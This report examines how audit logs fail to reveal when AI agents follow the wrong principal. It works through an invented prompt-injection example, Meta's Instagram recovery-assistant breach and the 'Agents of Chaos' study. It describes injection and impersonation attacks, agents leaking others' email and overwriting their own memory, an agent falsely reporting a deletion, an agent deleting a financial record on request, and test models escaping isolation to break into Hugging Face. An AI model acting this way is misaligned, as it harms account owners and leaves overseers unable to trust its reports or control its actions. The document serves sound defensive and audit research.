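# AI agents that obey the wrong principal: what audit trails show and what they miss

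## What an audit trail records, and whose instructions an agent follows

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by sending email, changing records or paying bills. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Organisations that run agents commonly keep an audit trail, a stored record of what a system did, when, and under which account, to consult when something goes wrong. The trail works tolerably well when the agent has malfunctioned or tried to exceed its permissions, but much less well when an attacker has got the agent to carry out the attacker's instructions. The agent may then make no errors and use only access it legitimately holds, while acting for a wrong principal, a person who had no right to direct it. One case of this kind involved Meta's account-recovery assistant and 20,225 Instagram accounts.

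In an invented example, Ortiz runs a small wholesale firm and has set up an agent with access to the firm's files and mailbox. One morning, four new lines appear in the agent's log.

| Time | Account | Action | Object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Ortiz, via agent | Open web page | Supplier's delivery page | Permitted |
| 09:14:31 | Ortiz, via agent | Search files | "price list" | Permitted |
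| 09:14:33 | Ortiz, via agent | Read file | prices-2026.xlsx | Permitted |
| 09:14:40 | Ortiz, via agent | Send email | prices-2026.xlsx to J. Hale, outside address | Permitted |

Suppose Ortiz asked the agent to check delivery dates on the supplier's page and then send the price list to Hale, a customer. The log would contain these four lines. Now suppose Ortiz asked only about the delivery dates, but somebody had hidden a sentence in the supplier's page telling any agent that read it to send the price list to Hale, who works for a competitor. The log would contain the same four lines, all true, in both cases.

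Real logs have much the same structure. Microsoft (2026), introducing a guide for investigators of its Copilot assistant, says the telemetry captures who initiated an interaction, when, and which resources it involved. Copilot's documented audit record has fields for the user, the time, the application, the agent's identifier, each file or message Copilot accessed, whether it read, created or modified the item, and whether the attempt succeeded. The user's prompt and the reply appear as identifiers. Investigators must use separate tools to see the text because, as TechInformed quotes from the guide, "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text."

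### Principals and permissions

Whether somebody is a principal depends on their role, and AI developers have begun to write the roles down. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, names three kinds of principal, which are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products. Other people in a conversation, other AI agents, documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email and not follow them directly. OpenAI's comparable scheme, the Chain of Command, assigns each instruction an authority level and settles conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. In the example, Ortiz is the deploying principal, the person or organisation that set the agent up and whose interests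 it is meant to serve, and the supplier's page has no authority to instruct the agent.

Computer systems enforce different distinctions. To open the mailbox, the agent presents a credential (a password, key or token that lets its holder act under an account). The mail server checks who is making the request (authentication) and whether that party may do what it asks (authorisation). Both checks give the correct result in both versions of the story, because the credential is genuine and Ortiz's account is allowed to send Ortiz's files to anyone.

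The hidden sentence is an indirect prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that an attacker gets a model to treat as an instruction, and it is indirect when it sits in material the agent reads during its work. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. The developer's instructions and the outside material enter the model as one stretch of text, and the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Database engines once had a similar problem with commands smuggled into form fields. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which mark the user's input so that the engine can never execute it. Language models cannot enforce such a marking. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training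 a model to favour its instructions over anything in the data, or by labelling the data as data. Anthropic's rule about shared emails is a similar measure, because it describes what a well-trained model should do but nothing in the way the model works guarantees that it will.

### Hardy's confused deputy

The underlying fault is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they gave the compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, a licence to write files in its own directory, SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The billing records were also in SYSX, and one user gave the compiler the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed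 the write because the compiler's licence covered SYSX, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy has trouble assigning blame, because the code that wrote the debugging file was correct until somebody granted the licence. He argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence on its home directory, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. A program is a confused deputy when it holds authority from one party and another party leads it to misuse that authority. Tymshare first added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not give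 the compiler one.

An access log at Tymshare would have shown a compiler writing to a file in its own directory, which it was authorized to do. Investigators could still have limited their search to account holders, because the culprit needed an account to run the compiler. Someone who hides an instruction for an agent in a web page doesn't need an account on the agent's system.

David C thinks engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but can only reduce the risk from a language model, an "inherently confusable deputy". The security firm Quarkslab instead concludes that the confused deputy is an authorisation problem, and that better prompts or smarter models are the wrong way to fix it. The firm built a toy medical assistant with a tool that fetched records for any patient number the model supplied. A stricter system prompt, the standing instructions a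 developer gives the model, blocked a direct request for somebody else's records, but the model still fetched them when a document contained a hidden instruction. When Quarkslab changed the tool to compare the requested number with the logged-in patient, the hidden instruction failed too.

That is persuasive for the medical assistant, but it does not help Ortiz, whose account is allowed to read the price list and email it. David C reports a more drastic proposal, under which a model that processes text from some party drops to that party's privileges. Ortiz's agent would then lose access to the mailbox as soon as it opened the supplier's page. That would stop the theft, but it would also prevent the agent from reading the same page for a legitimate email to a customer.

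### Account, action, instruction, interest

An investigator reading Ortiz's log needs to find out which account acted, what the agent did, whose instruction caused the action, and whose interest it served. An ordinary log records only the first two.

The word "attribution" tends to cover tracing an action to an account, to an instruction and to a responsible party. This causes trouble because the three can have different answers. Ortiz's account sent the file, but the instruction came from the web page. The person who hid the sentence might be responsible, but a court or an insurer could also look at Ortiz or at the company that sold the agent.

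An agent can also follow one person's instruction while serving another's interest. A customer might write in asking for the price list, and the agent might send it without consulting Ortiz. The instruction came from an outsider, but Ortiz would be glad of the sale. Or a fraudster posing as a customer might phone Ortiz and talk Ortiz into ordering the email. The agent would then be following Ortiz's instruction but serving the fraudster's interest.

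Tracing an instruction requires provenance, the record of where a piece of data or an instruction originated and how it reached the agent. Here the text of Ortiz's request and a copy of the page as the agent read it would help a lot. If Hale's address appears in the page but not in the request, the page is the likely source. David C suggests that developers consider logging the model's full input and output alongside its tool calls, which would preserve both texts. If both texts mention Hale, though, the log would not show which one influenced the model, and in either case someone would still have to find out who Hale is.

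### How much a clean log proves

A log in which every action was permitted feels reassuring. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to measure the reassurance. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose attackers hijack one session in 1,000, and reviewers find "all actions permitted" in 99% of honest sessions and in 95% of hijacked ones. The two percentages are close because a hijacked agent mostly uses permissions it already has. The probability that a session with a clean review is a hijacked one is then

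(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00096,

or 0.096%. Before the review it was 0.10%. Now add one field to the log, a flag for an instruction from an untrusted source, and suppose the flag is present in 90% of hijacked sessions and 2% of honest ones. The same sum gives about 4.3% for a flagged session.

| Finding (illustrative figures) | Share of hijacked sessions | Share of honest sessions | Probability of hijacking afterwards |
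|---|---|---|---|
| All actions permitted | 95% | 99% | 0.096% |
| Some action not permitted | 5% | 1% | 0.50% |
| Untrusted-source flag present | 90% | 2% | 4.3% |
| Untrusted-source flag absent | 10% | 98% | 0.010% |

The ratio between the two middle columns measures how strong each result is as evidence of hijacking. A clean review is 0.96 times as likely in a hijacked session as in an honest one, which is almost no evidence either way, while the flag is 45 times as likely. An investigator who starts from a credible complaint and puts the chance of hijacking at 50% would lower that estimate to 49% after a clean review and raise it to 98% after a flag. Without a complaint, most flags are false alarms. A million sessions would produce 900 correct flags and nearly 20,000 mistaken ones, so the flag is good for choosing which sessions to read but far too weak for a verdict. Refused actions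 are also worth checking, because David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, and failed tool calls may expose the early ones.

Microsoft's Copilot log has a field of this sort, which records whether Microsoft detected a "Cross Prompt Injection Attack" in each resource that Copilot accessed. A positive value means that a detector found a suspected injection in something the agent read, but it doesn't show that the agent acted on it. A negative value is only as reliable as the detector, and 90% may be a generous guess at the detector's accuracy. David C warns that attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways to get past a filter for known phrases.

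### Neighbouring cases

Some similar-looking incidents call for different evidence. A rightful user may ask for harm, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent's cooperation harmful compliance. In one of the paper's simulations, a fictional founder was winding up his company with the help of an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agent sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. Later, at the founder's request, it deleted the line recording a $35,000 transfer to him in a file of company assets. It balked only at rewriting the board minutes. The founder owned the account, gave the instruction and stood to benefit, so a log of that session would lead to the right person, provided he could not have the agent edit the log too.

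An agent may also do harm that nobody asked for. Lynch and colleagues use the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model pursues a motivation of its own against its user's instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got around the controls that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that "no human directed" these actions. Some of the agents adopted goals that other agents had passed along on an improvised message board, so an investigator still has to ask where a given instruction came from.

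A thief with a stolen password doesn't need the agent. The thief logs in as Ortiz and emails the file, and the account field is misleading because authentication has failed by accepting someone other than the rightful holder. Investigators may notice a login from an unfamiliar device or country, and the firm can cancel the credential. A hijacked agent, however, connects from its usual place with its own credential. Cancelling that credential shuts out the agent but leaves the hidden sentence in the page, where the next agent can read it.

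### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms that describe more exactly what Ortiz's log lacks. Accountability is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property of a system that makes accountability possible, because the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour and judging it from that evidence. The paper divides auditability into five dimensions, each with a question for the auditor. The last column of the table applies them to the hijacked version of Ortiz's morning.

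| Dimension | Auditor's question | Ortiz's log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Mostly answered: file, recipient and time are there |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Thin, though a fuller log could add retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the agent complied? | Only for rules that ignore who gave the instruction |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Defeated |
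| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Unaffected by the hijacking |

A wrong-principal case mainly damages responsibility attribution. Nian and colleagues give every step a responsibility chain that runs from the immediate executor back to the originating principal, and they measure the share of relevant steps for which an auditor can recover the whole chain. For the email, the true chain runs from the mail tool to the agent to whoever hid the sentence. The log supports only the first two links, and a reader will naturally assume the third is Ortiz. An auditor can't use the measure to detect this mistake, because computing it requires the true chain. Nian and colleagues also allow for a graph that connects one component to another when its output influenced the other's action, which fits a web page better than a chain of delegation does. They note that recent work on delegation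 deals with who may act, while tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains a largely open problem.

Policy checkability fails in part. A short proof shows that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. For example, Ortiz's log is enough to check the rule "This account may email files outside the firm" but not "The agent may email files only when Ortiz asks", because the log doesn't record whether Ortiz asked.

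Protecting a record from tampering does not ensure that its entries were accurate to begin with. Nian and colleagues grade integrity from no protection, to logs that allow only additions, to entries chained by cryptographic hashes so that altering one breaks the links after it, to digital signatures. Even a signature can show only that nobody changed an entry after signing, and one multi-agent ledger recorded forged messages as genuine.

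Nian and colleagues scanned six prominent open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings. Of these, 64% were tools that accept unchecked input from the model, the same fault Quarkslab built into its medical assistant. They also tested Aegis, a firewall that examines each tool call before it runs. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Its records are signed and hash-chained, which earns the top grade for integrity, but Nian and colleagues rate its support for responsibility attribution as partial because its traces record the immediate executor and the session, not the full chain upstream. Another method hides a statistical signal in generated text so that an auditor can tell which agent wrote each passage after the logs are gone. It assigned 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in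 the main tests, and achieved 22% to 24% attribution after the researchers removed every agent identifier. In a hijacking, though, the agent's identity is usually already known.

All of these tools come from Nian and colleagues' own group, and they have not yet completed an audit of a deployed system. Their limit on repairing records afterwards does not depend on the tests, because it follows from logic. If a field is missing from every entry and has left no trace elsewhere, no later analysis can recover it. For Ortiz that field is the source of the instruction, and the supplier's page may well have changed by the time anyone checks it.

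## Meta's account-recovery assistant and 20,225 Instagram accounts

High Touch Support was an AI-assisted tool that Meta ran for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that users could ask the tool to email them a link for setting a new password. Because locked-out users can't authenticate themselves by logging in, the tool has to rely on their access to email instead. If the link goes only to the address already on the account, only somebody who can read the owner's mail can use it.

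This protection depends on comparing the address the user types with the address on file. Because of what Meta calls "a bug in a separate code path", the system did not make the comparison properly. Attackers named somebody else's account, gave their own address and received the link. They could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the hackers who posted a video of the method on Telegram said it had failed on every account with a second factor. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that the trick let hackers complete two-factor authentication, but the article may have confused the one-time code for the reset with the second factor at login.

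Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and the discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. That averages about 460 accounts a day, though the attacks may have been concentrated towards the end. Press accounts differ on when the problem began. Tangermann cites Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw had existed for months, while Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, say hackers discovered it in May, although a photo caption in the same article says March.

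Meta did not tell Nebraska what had alerted it to the attacks. The timing suggests that the warning came from outside the company, because instructions were spreading on Telegram on 31 May, and that weekend hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House account and that of the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant. Meta says it disabled the tool and cancelled all outstanding links on the day it identified the attacks. Some people reported that takeovers continued after Instagram began notifying victims, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*.

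### Linking an address or sending a link

Journalists and Meta describe the request differently. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report, describes a hacker asking the assistant to link a new email address to the target's account. Krebs on Security adds that the assistant then sent that address a one-time code, which allowed a password reset. Meta mentions only a password reset link sent to an address with no previous connection to the account, not a request to link a new address.

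Both descriptions may be accurate, with the hackers reporting what they typed and Meta reporting what its servers did. An investigator would want to know which events took place, because they leave different traces. If the system only sent a link to the attacker's address, the owner's address would stay on file, and anyone who later compared the two would see the mismatch. If the system added the attacker's address to the account before sending the code, a later comparison could find a match, and the theft would look like a routine recovery unless Meta had kept a dated history of the addresses on each account.

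### What the 34,000 counts

The figure of 34,000 counts accounts "affected" and comes from internal Meta documents that Isaac and Tan saw for the *New York Times*. Hackers breached about 20,000 of these, gaining access to personal data, and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The 20,000 is evidently a rounding of the 20,225 in the Maine entry. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) uses the larger number in its headline, though the article itself distinguishes affected accounts from breached ones.

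Nobody has explained the other 14,000 or so, but the likely reason is Meta's definition for Nebraska, which counted users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had no second factor, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had "likely accessed". If an attacker reset a password but could not get into the account because the owner had a second factor, the account would not meet that definition but could still appear in an internal list of affected accounts.

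The total of 20,225 is probably a worldwide figure, although ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats it as a US one. Nebraska had 37 affected users and Maine had 30, and the two states hold about 1% of the US population. At that rate, the whole country would have had between 6,000 and 7,000 affected users. Two small states make a poor sample, but this estimate would have to be too low by a factor of three for all 20,225 to be in the US.

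### "Worked properly and functioned as intended"

Meta wrote that the tool "itself worked properly and functioned as intended". Much of this is true. The assistant was meant to take requests from people who couldn't log in and have reset links sent to them, and it did. It did not break into anything or exceed the permissions Meta had given it. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told the *New York Times* that back-end checks had failed and that the cause "wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

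The sentence is true only if "the tool" means the conversational part alone. Elsewhere in the same letter, Meta says the vulnerability was in High Touch Support and that disabling the tool removed the faulty code from production. The distinction hardly matters to the owner of a stolen account. Meta had built the tool to return accounts to their owners, but for 44 days it was a confused deputy, using Meta's authority to reset passwords for whoever was typing.

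The attack also differs from the one on Ortiz's agent, where the instruction was hidden in a web page. The Instagram attackers could give their instructions openly, because the assistant's job was to accept instructions from the person in the chat, and they lied about which account was theirs. Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* reports that some experts classed the attack as "prompt injection". Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift described it better when he told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

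### Owners and thieves in one count

Meta told Nebraska that its figure of 37 accounts was an upper bound, because the real owners might have accessed some of them legitimately. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* treats the full 20,225 as an upper bound too, which is reasonable if Meta counted the same way everywhere. But the article also says "at least 20,225", as does *this week in security*, which would make the figure a lower bound.

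The remark is the most useful one in the letter for an investigator because it shows that, five days after discovering the attack, Meta could not say for certain from its own server records which resets were thefts. The dates are uncertain for the same reason, since identifying the first malicious reset also requires telling it from a legitimate one.

Meta should have been able to sort some of the requests easily by running the missing check afterwards, comparing the address each link was sent to with the address on the account at the time. Where they matched, the request almost certainly came from the owner or from somebody already reading the owner's mail. Meta has not said whether it did this or whether it had kept the necessary data. The mismatches would still have included both attackers and owners, because an owner who has lost an old mailbox also has to supply a new address, and the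 bug made recovery easier for those owners.

A transcript of the chat would help less here than in Ortiz's case, because the instruction clearly came from the person in the chat and the open question is who that person was. In one screenshot that this week in security reproduces, the user tells the assistant "I've been hacked", which is what a real victim would write. Evidence that distinguishes attackers from real victims has to come from outside the conversation.

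| Record | What would suggest a thief | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Past addresses on the account | The new address has never appeared there | Owners change mailboxes |
| Device history | The account has never been used from this device | A new phone is a common reason for being locked out |
| Location | The request comes from far away | Attackers faked a location near the owner's |
| Other resets in the period | One address or device recurs across unrelated accounts | A careful thief uses a new address each time |
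| Activity after login | A changed username, or posts out of character | A thief may only read messages |
| The owner's answer | The owner denies making the request | Meta must ask through a contact older than the reset |

The location row is the only one the attackers are known to have manipulated. Krebs on Security reports that they used a service that made them appear to be in or near the target's home town, so a location log would have made the thief look more like the owner. The activity row gives fairly good evidence that the 3,500 or so renamed accounts were taken over, but more than 16,000 of the breached accounts lack that sign.

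The strongest evidence of whether an owner requested a reset is the owner's own answer, which an ordinary log does not contain. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, wrote publicly that her password had changed without her knowledge. Her statement is better evidence that she did not request the reset than any technical record could be. Meta put all the potentially affected accounts behind a checkpoint that required users to authenticate again. Asking each person who passed it "Did you request this reset?" would have taken little effort and turned much of the upper bound into a count, though some people would have forgotten and others would never have come back.

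### A missing check or a missing person

Meta attributes the fault to the failure of a routine check. Others say Meta had used software in a role that needed a suspicious human. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* gives the fullest version of the second explanation, though it also calls the fault "an ordinary engineering gap".

According to this argument, organisations never put many of their authorisation rules into software. A support worker could reset any customer's password, and the rule about when to do so was partly in a manual and partly in the worker's head. Engineers built the systems behind that worker on the assumption that someone had already approved any request that got through. An agent that takes over the job gets the worker's permissions but not the worker's discretion, and the systems still accept its requests. On this view,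 a person at Meta would have seen that a stranger was redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refused.

If the argument is right, an audit trail entry for an approved reset shows less when the approver is an agent than when it is a support worker. A worker's approval was weak evidence that somebody had considered the request, and an investigator could ask the worker why they approved it. The same entry under an agent's name shows only that the agent received the request and had permission to carry it out.

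However, the missing check explains this incident better, because the language model could not have caused the attack alone and was not necessary for it. If Meta had kept the assistant and the comparison of addresses had worked, the system would have rejected the attackers' addresses, no matter how persuasive the chat was. If Meta had used an ordinary web form with no AI, and the comparison had failed in the same way, the attackers would have typed the same two things into the form and received the same link.

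There was also often no support worker to notice a suspicious request. Reuters reports that Meta introduced the chatbot in March to address a longstanding lack of human support for people locked out of their accounts, and a security blog that Krebs quotes describes waits of weeks in an automated ticketing system. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs that attackers also talk support employees into granting access. A worker might well have balked at a request for the Obama White House account, but seems less likely to have questioned requests for thousands of lesser-known accounts, each coming from roughly the right town.

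Human staff would have reduced the scale, because they work slowly and one person's mistake does not repeat around the clock, a contrast Android Authority also draws. Someone handling a few dozen cases a day might have mentioned to a colleague that a lot of people seemed to be losing access to their mailboxes. Stack Overflow thinks monitoring could have caught the pattern by detecting one privileged action firing repeatedly "for accounts with nothing in common". That signal would not work as stated, because a recovery tool resets passwords for unrelated accounts all day when it is working well. A rise in the share of links going to unfamiliar addresses would have been a better signal.

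Stack Overflow's sample code changes a recovery address only if the requester has already authenticated as the account's owner. This check would stop the attack, but it would also block everyone who is locked out. Meta plans to compare the address with existing account information, which is better because it would help owners who can still read their old email. Those who can't would still need some other proof, and discretion is useful in judging it. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) credits AI with helping to raise the success rate for recovering hacked accounts by more than 30% in the United States and Canada.

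### After the letters

The account holders bore most of the direct loss. Krebs on Security reported that hackers claimed the short usernames they had taken could be resold for more than half a million dollars. Wong had her account back within ten minutes, but other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. Meta planned to notify users on 19 June and, according to its Maine entry, offered no identity-theft protection. Its shares fell more than 5% after the news, though Reuters notes that investors were already uneasy about its spending on AI.

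No lawsuit, fine or formal investigation over the incident appears to have become public. ClassActionU, a website that recruits claimants, has invited affected users to come forward. An older class action gives some idea of how Meta might respond to a lawsuit. In it, people locked out of hacked Facebook accounts accuse the company of failing to help them. According to the summary in MLex's *Meta moves to dismiss third amended complaint in class action* (2026), Meta argues that its terms do not guarantee access to an account. The summary is dated 14 April, three days before the date Meta gives for the start of the Instagram breach.

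Meta promised Nebraska that it would repair the check before relaunching the tool and would review similar recovery systems across its platforms. It is unclear whether the tool has come back. Several outlets reported that Meta had disabled its AI chatbot, but according to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, staff had agreed "to leave all products on" and pause only one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat". If that experiment was the faulty route into High Touch Support, the letter and the documents are consistent, and Meta's wider support assistant stayed in service throughout.

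## Personal assistants that obeyed strangers: the "Agents of Chaos" study

Meta built its recovery assistant to take requests from anyone who opened the chat. A personal assistant should be easier to protect because it has only one owner. In February 2026, a group led from Northeastern University set up six personal assistants and invited colleagues to mislead them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the results in sixteen case studies. In one, an agent gave a visitor other people's email without mistaking him for its owner. In another, an agent mistook a visitor for its owner and overwrote its own memory on the visitor's orders.

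### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat services, files and other tools. It can run on a personal computer, but the researchers gave each agent a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer on a hosting company's hardware) to keep it away from personal files. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. Owners and visitors could reach the agents by email or through Discord, a chat service. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, some making harmless requests and others trying to break them.

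The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. OpenClaw feeds those instructions to the model on every turn, along with notes on the agent's character and its user. Between conversations, an agent keeps little except what it has written in its memory files.

The raw logs are public. The study's website, Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), links claims in the paper to the Discord conversations and to OpenClaw's transcripts of the agents' sessions. Another page, Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions*, lists proposed corrections that came from checking the paper against the logs.

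### Case Study 2: other people's email

Ash belonged to Chris Wendler, one of the researchers. Just after midnight on 6 February, another researcher, Aditya Jannali, complained to Ash on a shared Discord channel that it kept telling him his emails had arrived empty. Ash apologised, reported faults in its mail software and suggested waiting for Chris to fix them. In these messages, Ash therefore referred to its owner as someone other than Jannali.

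Later that morning Jannali and Ash resumed in a private channel. Ash had no memory of the earlier conversation, so Jannali pasted in a transcript, and Ash apologised again. Jannali said Ash's failures had made him late and asked for "all the IDs and corresponding subjects". Ash listed only the four messages Jannali had sent. Jannali then mentioned emails from colleagues and asked for a table of everything since the day before. Within about a minute, Ash posted a file with the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to Jannali. When he complained that he was running out of time and asked for the text as well, Ash sent another file with the contents of nine unrelated emails.

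The contents seem to have been harmless, mostly number puzzles from Chris. Jarvis disclosed more in a similar test, in which the researchers planted a Social Security number and bank details in the mailbox of a fictional owner. It refused a direct request for the number but supplied it when a visitor asked for the whole email. Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for Natalie Shapira, who owned neither of them. Doug refused to arrange a meeting between Jannali and its owner, Andy, but revealed Andy's private email address in the process.

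Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents largely did what anyone asked, as long as the request did not look harmful. The agents judged the request itself and had no settled rule about whose requests to obey.

How far Jannali was a wrong principal is debatable. Shapira writes on the website that the agents had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked", so Jannali could reasonably expect help finding his own messages, and Ash at first gave him only those. The mandate can hardly have covered everyone else's mail, but nobody seems to have told Ash its limits.

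### Case Study 8: a stranger with the owner's name

Ash did distinguish its owner from other people when a request looked suspicious. A visitor repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused and referred the visitor to Chris. The visitor then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash checked the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, found that the new "Chris" was the same visitor, and refused again.

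Next the visitor opened a private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash could not see the earlier conversation from that channel, and it judged the visitor's identity by the display name and the tone of the messages. It accepted an order to shut down the system. It also overwrote the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

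The ID check probably worked the first time only because Ash could see one ID under two names. In the new channel it saw one ID under one name, and it had apparently never stored Chris's ID for comparison. Shapira and colleagues recommend writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions, but say this would be harder for agents that work across several platforms. Ash could edit its own instructions, so the ID would be safer in a file it could read but not change.

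The attack also damaged the evidence. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026), which tracks changes to the agents' files, shows two complete rewrites of Ash's long-term memory during the attack, ten minutes apart. After the second, the agent's name was "Amber" and the attacker still controlled the contents of the memory. Ash got its old name back in a later session, but the dashboard shows no rewrite of the memory file from that session. Anyone who consulted the file after the attack to find out whom Ash served would have read the attacker's version. The earlier text survives because the researchers had a record of each rewrite outside the file. The dashboard dates the attack to 11 February, but the paper's log index dates it to 10 February, perhaps because of time zones.

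### Two failures and the logs that would reveal them

The two cases look alike in an ordinary action log, where Ash's account reads or changes files as its permissions allow. But they need different remedies and evidence.

| | Case Study 2 | Case Study 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the instruction | Jannali, under his own name | A visitor, under the owner's name |
| Whom the agent took the sender for | A visitor | The owner |
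| What was missing | A rule about what visitors may have | A check that the name belonged to the owner |
| Would checking the sender's ID have helped? | No | Yes |
| What the log should record | The sender's ID, whose data the agent released, and the rule in force | The display name, the sender's ID, the owner's ID at that time, and the result of comparing them |

In Case Study 8, an investigator needs little more than a log showing that Ash treated an order as its owner's and carried it out, even though the sender's ID was not that of Chris, the owner. The investigator has to take Chris's ID from a copy that Ash could not edit, because the attacker could have had Ash change any other copy.

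In Case Study 2, Jannali's ID was correct, so there is no such contradiction. A check that flags any sender other than the owner would flag every conversation with a visitor, including the harmless ones. The investigator also has to know what Ash was allowed to do for visitors on 6 February. If the owner never wrote that down, the log can show that Ash gave Jannali other people's mail, but whether Ash broke a rule is a matter of opinion.

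Logs can easily lose the record of who sent a message. OpenClaw's *session-logs* documentation describes a transcript in which each message has a time and a role, such as "user" or "assistant". Ash could read Discord IDs, so a complete copy of the model's input would presumably contain them, but a summary that kept only the roles would label Chris, Jannali and the impostor all as "user".

Discord had already identified the impersonator's account correctly, so ordinary software could have compared that account's ID with Chris's before the message reached the model, much as Quarkslab's repaired medical tool compared patient numbers. Shapira and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they class the impersonation as partly a fundamental failure and trace it to the same mixing of instructions and data that makes prompt injection possible. Case Study 2 is the harder problem, because somebody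 has to decide in advance what each kind of visitor may ask for.

### Ash's accounts of its own conduct

Agents write a good deal about what they have done, in chat messages, daily logs and memory files. In the study, these accounts were often wrong, which is a risk for anyone tempted to use them as evidence, particularly when the technical log is thin.

| What the agent reported | What other evidence showed |
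|---|---|
| Ash had deleted an email containing a secret | The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website |
| Ash's record of a researcher's details was "gone" | The details remained in the text of the current conversation |
| Ash's file for Jannali covered the "last 100 emails" | The file had 124 records |
| Mira would stop carrying out Shapira's file requests | The researchers found no such rule in Mira's memory files |

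The first row comes from Case Study 1. Natalie Shapira had emailed Ash a made-up password as a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its local mail software with her approval. It announced "Email account RESET completed", but Chris found the message still in the online mailbox. He also had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

Ash then described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, under the phrase "Nuclear options work". It presented the story as confirmation that it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures", although it had just disabled its owner's mail setup at a visitor's request. The next day the researchers learned that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting Natalie's password "without authorization". Natalie had authorised the deletion, which had failed. Ash's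 owner, Chris, had not agreed to anything, and he lost his agent's email.

In a subtler example, Jannali pasted in the transcript of his conversation with Ash, and Ash listed its own mistakes, beginning with having blamed him for its broken email. Ash had just told him that it remembered nothing of the conversation, so this apparent confession was a summary of a document supplied by the person who wanted something from it. Someone who later asked Ash about the leaked emails might likewise get a fluent explanation built from whatever text was in front of the model.

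Sometimes an agent's account is accurate but leaves out the instruction the agent was following. On Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page where the agents introduce themselves, Mira's profile describes "cold-emailing everyone in the lab before anyone told me to stop". A reader would assume this was Mira's own idea. According to Shapira and colleagues, the researchers had told the agents to send greetings to lab members.

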